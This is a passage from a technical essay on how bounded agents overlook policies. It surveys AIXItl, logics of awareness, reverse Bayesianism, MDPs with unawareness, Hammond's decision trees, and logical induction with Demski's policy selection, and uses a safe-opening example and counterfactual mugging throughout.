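In every situation, the winning rating is at least as high as that of any program that meets the three conditions. But AIXItl leaves out other policies, however good they are. If l is 100, it leaves out a policy whose shortest program has 101 bits. It also leaves out policies that need more than t steps to choose an action, and short, fast policies that lack a short enough proof that they do not overrate themselves. Some of these have a longer proof, while for others the claim is true but cannot be proved in the chosen system of logic.

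Hutter also mentions that a program might choose excellent actions but be unable to justify a high rating for them in the time available. Similarly, a chess master might see the right move without being able to prove that it wins. AIXItl runs such a program but doesn't follow its advice, so it considers the policy but misjudges it.

With l = 100, there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, candidates. A machine that ran a billion billion of them every second would take about 40,000 years to choose each action. Yet a 100-bit program is only as long as twelve characters of ordinary text. Before its first action, the agent also has to check 2^(l_P) possible proofs, and l_P is typically much larger than l. Even an l_P of 200 would mean checking more than 10⁶⁰ strings. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2001) describes a more efficient search, which solves any well-defined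 problem as quickly as the fastest program for it, apart from a factor of 5 and some smaller additive terms. It too ignores programs that lack a proof of correctness.

### Is this only approximation error?

A defender of the universal prior might reply that AIXI has already settled which policy is best, and that a real agent merely approximates it. Hutter similarly writes that his theory has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) acknowledges that AIXI is not computable, but suggests that an agent's average score over all computable worlds can in principle improve continuously with more computation and data.

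This reply is right that the agent needs no new beliefs about the world when it finds a better policy. The universal prior already determines the policy's value, which is how the test at the safe identified an unconsidered policy. More computation also helps. Leike and Hutter show that ε can shrink towards zero over time, at any computable rate, while the policy remains limit computable. Hutter expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as l, t and l_P grow.

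However, someone who uses ten digits of pi knows how large the error can be. A limit-computable search gives no such bound, and the agent has to act on its current guess even if that guess is bad.

Leaving a policy off the list also puts no limit on how much an agent can lose, even when all its estimates are exact. By contrast, an agent that has estimated the value of every policy to within $1 can lose at most $2 by following the one that looks best. The agent at the safe correctly valued every policy it considered and still lost about $990. Similarly, raising l from 100 to 101 roughly doubles the number of AIXItl's candidates, and the best of the new ones may be slightly or enormously better than the old winner. The average score over all worlds might still rise smoothly, because the jumps come at different lengths in different worlds, but an agent in any one world can still face a large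 jump.

Calling the gap an approximation error also doesn't explain which policies an agent has missed. Two searches can approach the same best policy while trying candidates in different orders. Suppose one agent reaches "run F, then dial its output" within the hour and another does not. The first opens the safe, and the second takes the $10. The agents have the same prior and goal, so only a description of their searches can explain the difference.

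On each turn, AIXItl follows whichever program now has the highest rating, so it switches to a policy that comes out on top late. Hutter notes that switching can go badly because a program may be unable to continue a strategy that another one started, just as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game. In AIXI's worlds, this difficulty is the only reason to stay with the old policy. But if a predictor is involved, the agent's readiness to switch may already have affected what the predictor did. Abram Demski has also questioned whether an updateless agent should judge policies by so broad a prior.

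## How have logicians and economists modelled options an agent has not thought of?

The universal prior gives a weight to every computable world but does not record which policies the agent has examined. Logicians and economists have built models that do contain records of this kind. The logicians wanted to describe reasoners who do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and the economists wanted to describe people who have not conceived of everything that could happen to them, for instance when they buy insurance. Neither group had updateless agents in mind, so one has to check whether each model can represent an overlooked policy. A convenient test is the safe example, in which the agent knew that F prints the code and that the code opens the safe, but failed to put the two together.

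### Belief with and without awareness

In the standard logic of belief, as in Moore's system, an agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible, so it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs.

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, presented several logics without this feature, and they published a fuller version in 1988. One of these logics divides belief in two. Implicit belief is belief in the standard sense. The model also includes a list of sentences of which the agent is aware, and the agent explicitly believes a sentence only if it is on the list as well. Writing L for implicit belief, A for awareness and B for explicit belief,

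Bφ = Lφ and Aφ.

An agent can now explicitly believe both p and "if p then q" without explicitly believing q, because q may not be on the list.

The logic does not determine which sentences go on the list of those an agent is aware of. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, mention two ways to interpret awareness. An agent may be aware of a sentence if it is familiar with the basic propositions in it, or if it can compute whether the sentence is true within some time t. Unawareness in the same logic can therefore mean that the agent lacks a concept or that it lacks computation.

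The two readings give different lists in the safe example. If awareness is a matter of concepts, the agent that mistook the steel door for a piece of wall is aware of no sentence about safes. On this reading, the agent that knows about the safe and the program is aware of every sentence built from those terms, so it explicitly believes that running F and dialling its output will open the safe, although it has overlooked this plan. It also explicitly believes that the code is 481516, although it has not run F.

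If awareness means being able to compute the answer in the time available, "the code is 481516" is off the list for an agent with a minute to spare and on the list for an agent with two hours, which seems right. But "the plan with F would work" is on the list even for an agent that has never considered the plan, because the agent could confirm it in a moment if asked. This definition therefore misses the agent's problem, which was that nobody raised the question.

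The list can also be read more strictly, as containing only the sentences the agent has actually put to itself so far. This reading fits an overlooked policy well, since the agent implicitly believes that the policy would work but gains the explicit belief only when the sentence goes on the list. The considered set corresponds to the policies mentioned in the listed sentences. The drawback of this flexibility is that the model does not distinguish between sentences that are absent because the agent lacks a concept, lacks time or never thought of them. The logic also does not explain how the list grows.

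Halpern and Rêgo studied agents that know their lists are incomplete. In the original logic, an agent cannot express "there is something I am unaware of" without mentioning what it is. They added variables that range over sentences, so that the agent could make the general claim. In this first version, an agent could not be unsure whether its list was complete. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, fixed this by letting different worlds have different languages. This sort of doubt would help an agent with a small considered set, because it could suspect that there is a plan better than taking the $10 without having any idea what the plan is.

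### Why a fixed set of states leaves no room

Economists usually describe knowledge with events, which are sets of possible states of the world, whereas logicians use sentences. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the economists' framework cannot represent an otherwise normal agent that is unaware of some event. They assumed that an agent unaware of an event does not know that the event holds, does not know that it does not know this, and is unaware of its own unawareness. They also assumed that an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event. Suppose an agent is unaware of E. It is then also unaware that it is unaware of E, so it does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. But no agent ever knows that it is unaware of E, so "the agent does not know that it is unaware of E" holds in every state.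 The agent therefore fails to know something that holds in every state. If agents always know such things, they are never unaware of anything. If we assume only that agents know whatever follows from what they know, an agent that is unaware of one event knows nothing.

Both of these final assumptions concern reasoning ability, and an agent short of computation satisfies neither, so the theorem does not apply to computational unawareness. But events still describe it poorly, because an event is a set of states, however that set is worded. If F prints 481516 in every state, then "dialling 481516 opens the safe" and "dialling F's output opens the safe" are the same event, so the model cannot represent an agent that is sure of one and unsure of the other.

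### New acts split the states, new consequences add to them

Another response is to let the set of states change. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) construct states from the acts available to an agent and their possible consequences. Each state is a function that assigns a consequence to every available act.

Take the woman who has to meet a friend across town. She is aware of two acts, the bus and a taxi, and of two consequences, being on time and being late. There are four states, to which she might give these probabilities:

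- bus on time, taxi on time: 0.4
- bus on time, taxi late: 0.1
- bus late, taxi on time: 0.3
- bus late, taxi late: 0.2

Now she thinks of a new act, asking the friend to come to her. Each of the four states must also specify the result of this act, so each splits in two and there are 2³ = 8. The new act therefore refines the set of states. A new consequence extends the set instead. If she thinks of one, such as the friend giving up and going home, each of her two original acts has three possible results and there are 3² = 9 states. Four are the old ones, and in the other five the bus, the taxi or both make her miss the friend.

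Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep the ratios between the old states' probabilities after such a change. If she gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2, the probabilities of the old four fall to 0.32, 0.08, 0.24 and 0.16, and the first is still four times as likely as the second. Bayes' rule likewise keeps the ratios among the remaining states when an agent learns that some states are impossible. Because reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios when states are added, an agent that later rules out the new states returns to its original probabilities.

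When she thinks of a new act, the two halves of each old state share that state's original probability. The 0.1 for "bus on time, taxi late" might become 0.08 for the half in which asking the friend works and 0.02 for the half in which it doesn't. The rule does not constrain this division, so the new act's chance of success can be anything from 0 to 1. That is reasonable for an act whose effects she has never had an opinion about.

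This result is wrong for the agent at the safe. Suppose it adds "run F, then dial its output" to its million numbers and the exit. Every old state splits in two, one in which the plan works and one in which it fails. But the agent already knows that F prints the code, so the plan works in every state in which one of the numbers does. The new states in which it fails should get probability zero. The rule permits this but does not require it, even though the agent's beliefs already determine that probability. When an agent has missed a policy only for lack of computation, the model therefore works only if the agent makes the missing inference by some other means. An updateless agent also has less need to split states, because its prior P(h; π) already gives a probability to each history under every policy, including those it has not examined.

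### Objections to fixed ratios

*How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so your probability that the singer is Bob is 1/2, and so is your probability that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the probabilities of "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep their ratio, they must stay equal, which leaves no probability for the other tenant.

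Mahtani's example refutes a version of the rule that protects the ratios between all propositions not built out of others on the agent's list. A version closer to Karni and Vierø's own protects only the ratios between the most specific possibilities, here Bob and the landlord. You could then give each of them 0.4 and the other tenant 0.2, which would raise the probability of a tenant to 0.6.

Pettigrew has a counterexample to this version too. You know nothing about Jan's politics and assign a probability of one third to each of liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You still don't know how common any of these views is, so you assign a quarter to each of the four. You now think Jan is twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, although you have gained no evidence. One could object that the two sorts of liberal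 are only subcategories. Pettigrew replies that, in politics at least, whether a view counts as a main category is a poor guide to how many people hold it.

He notes that in both examples the new idea splits some of the old possibilities and leaves others whole. By contrast, a new act in Karni and Vierø's model always splits every state into the same number of parts, so someone who spreads her probabilities evenly over four states, and then evenly over eight, keeps the same ratios between the probabilities of the original four.

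Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object for a different reason. A man's partner tells him she will be working late, but he sees her go into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just close friends. Someone then suggests a possibility he had not thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This should make him less confident of an affair relative to mere friendship, because it offers an innocent explanation of what he saw. A new possibility that bears unequally on the old ones should therefore change the ratio of their probabilities.

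In these examples, the new idea concerns what the world may be like. By contrast, when the agent at the safe thinks of the plan with F, it gains no reason to think 481516 more or less likely than 000007, or to change any other ratio. So the critics' cases count against keeping ratios fixed when the agent was missing a hypothesis. When the gap is purely computational, the rule is correct, though trivial. Pettigrew examines six arguments for Bayes' rule and finds that, extended to awareness growth, they support three different norms, one of which puts no constraint on the new probabilities. He concludes that rationality constrains the response to new awareness much less tightly than the response to new evidence.

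### Searching for actions

In the models described so far, the new act appears without the agent searching for it. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) model the search in *MDPs with Unawareness*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states. Each action it takes in a state gives a reward and leads to another state with some probability. Their agent knows only some of the actions it could take, but it can always explore. Exploring leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. The agent cannot take an action until it has discovered it.

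They model an agent that suspects there are actions it has not thought of, and it may know a good deal about them. For example, someone looking for a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem about the limits of fast computation, knows that finding one would pay very well but doesn't know what the proof is. They set aside agents that do not suspect they are missing anything, since such an agent would have no reason to explore.

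The model represents the difficulty of the search by D(j, t), the probability that the t-th exploration succeeds when all earlier ones have failed and j actions remain to be found. When someone feels for the power button on a new phone, D rises with t, because the button must be somewhere on a small surface. When someone looks for a proof, D falls, because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists. When someone tests possibilities at random, D stays constant.

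Whether the agent can learn to do nearly as well as if it had known every action from the start depends on the sum

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

If each term is below 1 and the sum is finite, no method of learning is sure to get there. If the sum is infinite, some method does. (For a process with only one state, the negative result uses D(j, t), where j is the actual number of missing actions.)

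A pair of examples makes the condition easier to check. Number the attempts from 2, and suppose that attempt t succeeds with probability 1/t. The probability that every attempt up to the n-th fails is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)…(1 − 1/n) = 1/2 × 2/3 × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n.

After attempt 100 the agent has a 1% chance of still missing the action, and after attempt 1,000 a 0.1% chance. It finds the action eventually with probability 1. Now suppose that attempt t succeeds with probability 1/t². Since 1 − 1/t² equals (t − 1)/t × (t + 1)/t, nearly everything in the product cancels again, and the chance of failing every time is

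(n + 1)/(2n).

The probability that the agent has not found the action is 55% after attempt 10 and 50.5% after attempt 100. It approaches 50% as the attempts continue, so an agent that explores forever has a 50% chance of never finding the action.

The sums behave as the theorem requires. The terms 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grow without limit, while 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … comes to about 0.645. The general argument rests on two bounds. For any success probability x, the chance of failure 1 − x is at most e^(−x), so the chance of failing every time is at most e to the minus the sum, which goes to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, Halpern and colleagues show that the chance of failing every time is at least

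(1 − c)^(sum/c),

where every success probability is at most c. With 1/t² from t = 2, c is 1/4, and the two bounds put the chance of failing forever between about 47.6% and 52.5%. The true value is 50%.

The search takes longer when the sum grows more slowly. If the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, as it does with 1/t, the time needed to reduce the chance of failure to δ is polynomial in 1/δ. If it grows like the logarithm of the logarithm, the time is exponential in 1/δ.

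Their learning method, URMAX, explores in each state until the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is its current guess at the number of states. For one state and δ = 0.05, the target is about 4.4. An agent that picks at random among a million possible actions, one of them useful, would have to explore about 4.4 million times. An agent that picks among the 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ policies for ten yes-or-no observations would need about 8 × 10³⁰⁸ attempts. Over unlimited attempts the sum is infinite in both cases, so an agent can satisfy that condition and still have no prospect of finding the policy in time.

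Halpern and colleagues normally assume that an action is easier to find when more are missing. They also give an example without this assumption, in which attempt t succeeds with probability 1/(t + j) when j actions are missing. If the agent knows that at most ten actions are missing, it can explore for long enough to be nearly sure of finding them, because if any are missing, the probability that its first 90 attempts all fail is at most 10%. If it knows of no such limit, it learns little from 90 failures, because 810 actions could be missing, which would make the probability of those failures 90%, and the best of these actions could be worth at least ten times what the agent is getting.

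This model fits a policy hidden only by lack of computation better than any of the models above. Halpern and colleagues write that in chess, exploring corresponds to thinking, and thinking without result uses up valuable time. Their hidden actions are things the agent could do and could in principle describe, such as a combination of key presses or a text that sets out a proof. However, the model takes the probability of finding such an action as an input and does not describe the search itself. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), the sequel to *MDPs with Unawareness*, states that the model is compatible with several interpretations of unawareness. The missing action may therefore be a plan the agent never put together or one for which it lacks the concepts.

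An agent using URMAX learns the effects of a new action by trying it many times, whereas the agent at the safe has one try and can value the plan from what it already believes. The URMAX agent's score is its average reward over an unlimited future, so the time it spends exploring eventually has a negligible effect on the score. Its rewards depend only on what it does, so no predictor can reward it for a policy.

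### Worlds that logic rules out

The plan with F was worth nearly $1,000 because of an inference the agent had not made. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on a 1967 suggestion by the philosopher Ian Hacking to give an account of probabilities for agents that have not made all their inferences. In the usual theory, an agent considers only logically possible worlds, so it must be certain of every logical truth. Pettigrew instead uses the worlds that are personally possible for the agent, which are those it has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. Some of these may be logically impossible.

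Suppose an agent has opinions on three sentences, A, B and C, but has not noticed that C is equivalent to "A or B". All eight ways of making the three sentences true or false are then personally possible for the agent. It may therefore be 70% confident of A and only 40% confident of C, even though C follows from A.

The usual argument against such opinions is that they lead to a sure loss. The agent would pay $6.90 for a bet that returns $10 if A is true, and would sell for $4.10 a bet that returns $10 if C is true. It would then lose $2.80 if A and C are both true or both false, and $12.80 if only C is true. If only A is true, it would gain $7.20. That last case is logically impossible, but the agent has not ruled it out, so from its point of view the loss is not sure. Pettigrew concludes that its opinions are not irrational.

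Once the agent notices that C means "A or B", only four worlds remain. C is true in every one of them where A is true, so the loss is now certain and the agent has to change its opinions. The probability of C must be at least that of A and at least that of B, and at most their sum. If the agent then finds out that A and B can't both be true, three worlds remain, and the probability of C must equal that sum.

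The agent reached four worlds by ruling out others. It did not learn the truth of any sentence it had an opinion on, because it had no opinion on "C means A or B". In other cases, an agent does have an opinion on the logical fact it learns. Einstein already knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit when he found that his field equations entailed it. A scientist in his position is certain of the oddity, so she has already ruled out the world in which the equations are true and the oddity is absent, and ruling it out again changes nothing. But if she also has an opinion on whether the equations entail the oddity, learning that they do can raise her confidence in the equations. Pettigrew argues that an account of logical learning needs both ways of learning.

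He also notes that an agent's set of worlds grows when it starts to consider a new sentence. Suppose the agent at the safe is certain that F prints the code and that the code opens the safe. When it first considers the sentence "running F and dialling its output opens the safe", its one world becomes two, because it has not yet ruled out that the sentence is false. A little reasoning then removes the world where the sentence is false. In this model, an agent that overlooks the plan has no opinion on the sentence, while an agent that has thought of the plan but doesn't see that it works still has a logically impossible world in its set.

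The model can therefore represent an overlooked policy, although it does so in the same way as a missing concept. The agent that took the door for a piece of wall also has no opinion on the sentence. Once the sentence has come up, however, that agent needs evidence that there is a safe, while the agent that overlooked a policy can rule out the unwanted world by reasoning alone.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, criticises approaches of this type. If an agent need only be certain of what holds in every world it has not ruled out, any sentence might be false in a world that someone has not ruled out, so the requirement seems empty. Pettigrew replies that even if there is no sentence of which the norm requires everyone to be certain, it may still require each agent to be certain of some sentences. For example, he has taught logic many times and has proved that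 "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so the norm requires him to be certain of it. He would violate the norm if some malfunction left him only 50% confident.

Pettigrew thinks some logical ignorance deserves criticism, and he uses a theorem of I. J. Good to say when. According to the theorem, an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. An ideal agent, which can think without spending time or effort, should therefore know every logical truth. For other agents, it depends on how much time and effort the thinking would take. This agrees with the earlier verdicts on the agent in a hurry and the agent with an hour to spare. But Good's theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent would do with the information. In counterfactual mugging Omega does react, and an agent that updates on the coin does worse on average for having seen it.

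### Trees that grow and trees cut short

*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) models new options and limited computation together. A decision tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs, and each path through it ends in a consequence. To find the best plan, one works backwards from the ends, giving each chance point the average of the values that follow it and each choice point the largest of the values that follow it.

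A tree may be too large for this, as it is in chess. The agent can then cut off everything beyond certain points and put at each cut an estimate of the value it would have found by working through the missing part. Some chess programs get such estimates by playing many partly random games from the position and averaging the results.

A tree may also grow in ways that the agent did not model, which Hammond calls enlivenment. He illustrates it with Odysseus and the Sirens. Earlier sailors saw only a choice between a short route past the Sirens' island and a long detour. The sorceress Kirke (Circe) tells Odysseus that the Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths, which makes the detour look best. She then points out that the crew could plug their ears with wax, and finally that Odysseus could leave his own ears open if the crew tied him to the mast.

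Kirke's advice fills different kinds of gaps. Her warning gives Odysseus a hypothesis that the earlier sailors lacked. The wax and the ropes are new policies made up of actions he could already take, and once he knows the danger, he can see the value of these policies without learning more about the Sirens. Hammond treats both the warning and the policies as enlivenment.

An agent that expects to have new ideas can allow for them. Hammond inserts a point in the tree where, with probability η, a new branch opens up. If v is the value of going on as planned and v⁺ the estimated value of the new branch, the point is worth

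(1 − η) × v + η × v⁺.

Suppose an agent can take $10 at any time, and thinks there is a 5% chance that, if it waits, it will think of something worth $200. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × $10 + 0.05 × $200 = $19.50. The agent can calculate this without knowing what the idea will be, as long as it can estimate roughly how good the idea is likely to be. Hammond's main result is that the usual argument for maximising expected utility still holds in finite trees of this sort when estimates replace consequences at the points where the tree is cut off. He grants that the result doesn't show whether the estimates are justified.

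Hammond uses enlivenment for computational unawareness as well as for missing hypotheses. The possibilities it adds include those that belonged in the tree all along but that the agent had to leave out for computational reasons. Overlooking a policy also differs from truncation, in which the agent knows that something is missing and puts a number in its place. When the agent at the safe overlooked the plan with F, its tree had no branch or number for it.

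Hammond's chess example shows the difference. In a 2006 game against the program Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, made a queen move that he had planned for several turns and checked repeatedly. The program checkmated him on the next move. Kramnik knew every rule he needed, and thousands of weaker players would have seen the threat. The mating move was missing from the tree he was using, so his mistake was not that he had cut off a line of play and misjudged its value. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had become fixed on his earlier plan and failed to revise his model when the position changed.

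In Hammond's paper, the closest match to a considered set is the shortlist, which he takes from the economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti. An agent with too many options first picks out a few, perhaps arbitrarily, and then chooses the best of those. This describes an agent that has evaluated three policies out of a billion, except that people who draw up a shortlist usually know which options they are leaving off.

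Hammond also argues that no single model could contain everything that might ever enliven a tree, and he criticises theories of growing awareness that rely on such a model. His argument is persuasive for many surprises but weaker for policies, because the set of all functions from ten yes-or-no observations to two actions is finite and takes one line to define. The agent can therefore specify the complete model, even though it cannot search it.

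He advises building the best model one can, acting on it, and being ready to revise it before each new decision. At each decision, the agent considers only what can still happen and is not bound by earlier plans. Whether an updateless agent should decide this way is the point in dispute. In counterfactual mugging, working backwards through the tree gives paying after tails a value of −$100, whether the agent first thought of paying before or after the toss.

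## What does a logical inductor believe about policies it has not examined?

An agent short of computing time may have to act on a mathematical claim, such as "this policy has an expected utility above 0.9", before it can check whether the claim is true. Pettigrew's account describes which opinions such an agent may reasonably hold, but not how to arrive at them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for doing so. Each day the algorithm outputs a finite list of sentences with their probabilities, so one can check whether the list includes a claim about a given policy.

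### A market in unproved sentences

The algorithm receives a slow stream of theorems. By day n the stream has produced a finite set Dₙ, which only grows. Dₙ might contain everything that the usual axioms of arithmetic prove in at most n characters. The algorithm's task is to give sensible probabilities to sentences long before their proofs appear.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. Write Mₙ(φ) for the price of the sentence φ on day n. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.75 stands for a probability of 75%. Each day goes as follows:

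1. The stream releases more theorems.
2. Traders, which are computer programs, submit rules that state how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's.
3. The algorithm sets the day's prices, and the rules turn into trades.

An efficient trader may compute for longer each day, but its running time must be polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ. Its rule must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price changes the order only a little. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" by buying when the price is below 50 cents and selling when it isn't. If a trader with a continuous rule buys at low prices and sells at high ones, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

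A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood that is consistent with the theorems released so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem arrives on day 20. The trader has risked at most $10 by then, and afterwards it makes a certain profit of $0.50 every day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30 cost $5 together, and they are worth at least $10 once "φ or ψ" is a theorem.

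A logical inductor is a market in logical sentences that no efficiently computable trader exploits. For any one trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm therefore combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader makes no trades. The sentences can also describe other agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the sentence "the opponent will cooperate". While proofs are still coming in, the price of that sentence is an agent's confidence in cooperation.

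Prices eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient program can detect, since otherwise a trader could use the pattern to get rich. If nobody can predict distant digits of pi, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for large n. If an efficient program can write out an endless series of theorems, the later ones are priced near $1 by about the time the program writes them out, however long their proofs are.

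Suppose there is an endless row of safes like the earlier one, each with its own code and a program for printing it, and the programs take longer and longer to run. If the codes are unpredictable, the price of "the code of safe n is 481516" approaches a millionth of a dollar as n grows. If a short argument shows that every program prints the right code, the price of "program n prints the code of safe n" approaches $1, long before anyone could run program n. The agent at the single safe had to start with these probabilities.

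But such results hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor could set every price to zero on day 23 and still meet the definition, because no trader can make unbounded gains from one day of bad prices. So the definition alone does not constrain the market's prices for claims about a policy on the day an agent has to choose.

### Sentences without a price

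The algorithm's list for a given day is finite, while the language has infinitely many sentences. A sentence that is not on the list has the value 0 by definition. Garrabrant and colleagues want explicit lists so they can separate what a reasoner already knows from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a sum of fifteen or so ones is even.

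If neither φ nor its negation is on the list, both have the value 0. The 0 for φ therefore doesn't represent certainty that φ is false, since a reasoner who was certain of that would give the negation a probability of 1.

The 0 has strange effects on the estimated value of a policy. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues estimate an unknown utility U, to a precision of k steps, by

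E(U) = (1/k) × [M("U > 0") + M("U > 1/k") + … + M("U > (k − 1)/k")].

If k = 10 and the market correctly prices the sentences about a policy worth 0.75, the first eight have a price of 1 and the last two a price of 0, so the estimate is 0.8. If none of the ten sentences is on the list, the estimate is 0, the same as for the worst possible policy.

An agent might instead estimate U conditional on following the policy. The conditional price of φ given ψ is normally the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. To keep their proofs simple, Garrabrant and colleagues set it to 1 if ψ has a price of 0. If "the agent follows this policy" is not on the list, its price is 0, so every price conditional on it is 1, and so is the estimated utility. The same missing entry therefore makes the policy look worthless under one formula and perfect under the other, although the inductor has not assessed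 the policy in either case.

A logical inductor is therefore close to unaware of a sentence about a policy's value when that sentence is not on its list. This resembles the strict reading of Fagin and Halpern's lists, on which an agent is aware only of the sentences it has considered. Unlike their logic, the algorithm also determines how the list grows. A sentence gets a price once some trader already in the merged group has an order for it. The sequence in which the algorithm adds traders is in effect a search sequence, so two logical inductors that add them in different sequences may price sentences about the same policy at very different times.

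The gap is computational, because the language is fixed from the start and the algorithm can write down every sentence in it. Nor does the 0 last unless it is deserved. If the axioms do not refute φ, its price in the limit is at least

C × 2^(−κ(φ)),

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant. This resembles the weight that a world gets in the universal prior. But an agent that has to act today and reads only the prices cannot distinguish a policy that the market has refuted from one that it hasn't reached.

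A logical inductor can also price a sentence about a policy that the agent never considers. Some trader may have found it profitable to trade in the sentence "running F and dialling its output opens the safe", making its price accurate, while the agent goes through the million fixed numbers and takes the $10. Garrabrant and colleagues list as a drawback that their algorithm makes no decisions, including decisions about what to think about next. An agent built on it therefore needs a separate list of candidate policies.

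### Choosing a program early

An updateless agent also has to go back to its earlier beliefs, and a logical inductor makes this difficult. Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that can take $5 or $10 and knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward provided that a powerful predictor, which doesn't know b, expects it to take the $5 when b is 0. An agent that knows b and acts on its latest beliefs takes the $10 either way. When b is 0, the large reward isn't available, and when b is 1, its choice can't change what it would have done if b were 0, so it misses the large reward. Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret, which is easier for people who behave the same way whether or not they have one.

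A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by returning to its prior and choosing a policy there. But a logical inductor's later prices do not come from its earlier ones by ruling out possibilities and rescaling the rest, so there is no prior to return to. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses an early day of the market instead. For the n-th decision problem, the agent

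1. runs the market up to day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n, such as log n,
2. uses that day's prices to choose a program p from a finite set Pₙ,
3. runs the market on to day n, gives p the full list of prices Mₙ, and takes whatever action p returns.

Write m for f(n). The chosen program is

bestₙ = argmax over p in Pₙ of E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ),

which means the p that gives the highest expected utility by the prices of day m. In a small share of problems, the agent ignores this and runs a member of Pₙ picked in a way that the early market can't predict, so that evidence comes in about programs it would otherwise leave alone.

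The formula uses an unknown x instead of n because of the gap in the list. The number n may be so long that on day m nobody trades in sentences that mention it. Demski's agent therefore chooses one program for a whole batch of problems. If f(n) is the logarithm to base 2, rounded down, an agent that faces problem 1,500,000 chooses on day 20 for every x from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. Demski thinks this loses little, because the program can later consult sentences about the actual n.

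Pₙ is this agent's considered set. The agent never runs a program outside it, even if the market prices that program correctly. No finite set contains every program, so Pₙ has to grow with n for the best one to enter eventually. Even then, it may take a long time to enter. If Pₙ added programs in order of length and held n of them at problem n, a 100-bit program would enter at about the 10³⁰th problem.

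Pₙ also has to grow slowly. The estimate for any one program improves with time, but if new programs are added too quickly, most programs in the set will be recent ones with poor estimates, and the agent picks the program with the highest estimate. Suppose one well-studied program is worth 0.6 and the market prices it correctly. Each new program is worth 0.5, but the market prices it at 0.3 or 0.7, independently and with equal chance. With one new program, the agent makes the wrong choice half the time. With ten, at least one is priced at 0.7 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so the agent almost always chooses a program worth 0.5 over the one worth 0.6, and expects to get 0.7.

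Traders can correct this overvaluation if they have enough time. Without predicting which program the agent will pick, a trader can find every program priced within 0.05 of the top and bet, for each, that the agent will get less than the price if it runs that program. The bets on programs that the agent doesn't run are void, and the remaining one makes a profit of 0.2. The trader would exploit the market if the overvaluation continued, so in a logical inductor the overvaluation has to die away. In general, the band around the top price has to be narrower than the overvaluation and shrink along with it. The trader has to search all of Pₙ in the computing time available at the early stage, which limits how fast Pₙ can grow. Demski does not work out the permissible rate, though he thinks it quite likely that there is one.

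The considered set therefore depends on how early the agent chooses. If f grows more slowly, the agent chooses using prices that reflect less computation, as an updateless agent is meant to. But traders then have less time to assess new programs, so Pₙ has to grow more slowly too. An agent that chooses before it knows the safe's code may also choose before it has thought of running F.

There is often a gap between the two, because noticing the plan takes a moment and running F takes an hour. A short program, such as "take the action to which Mₙ assigns the highest value", can also stand in for many longer ones by leaving the computation to the late market. In the row of safes, this program would dial the right number whenever the market had found the code by day n, even though "run F" was not on the agent's list.

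The agent cannot reconsider its earlier choices, so programs that enter the set after problem n help only with later problems. Demski also sketches a version in which one program governs a whole series of actions, and the agent cannot replace the program it first chooses. That program may or may not be sophisticated enough to copy a better one it comes across. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be one that its earlier self would endorse, but he saw no sign that this approach would produce it.

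### How early is early enough?

Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd as tails and even as heads. By day n the market has priced "the digit is odd" close to 1, and an agent that acts on that price refuses to pay.

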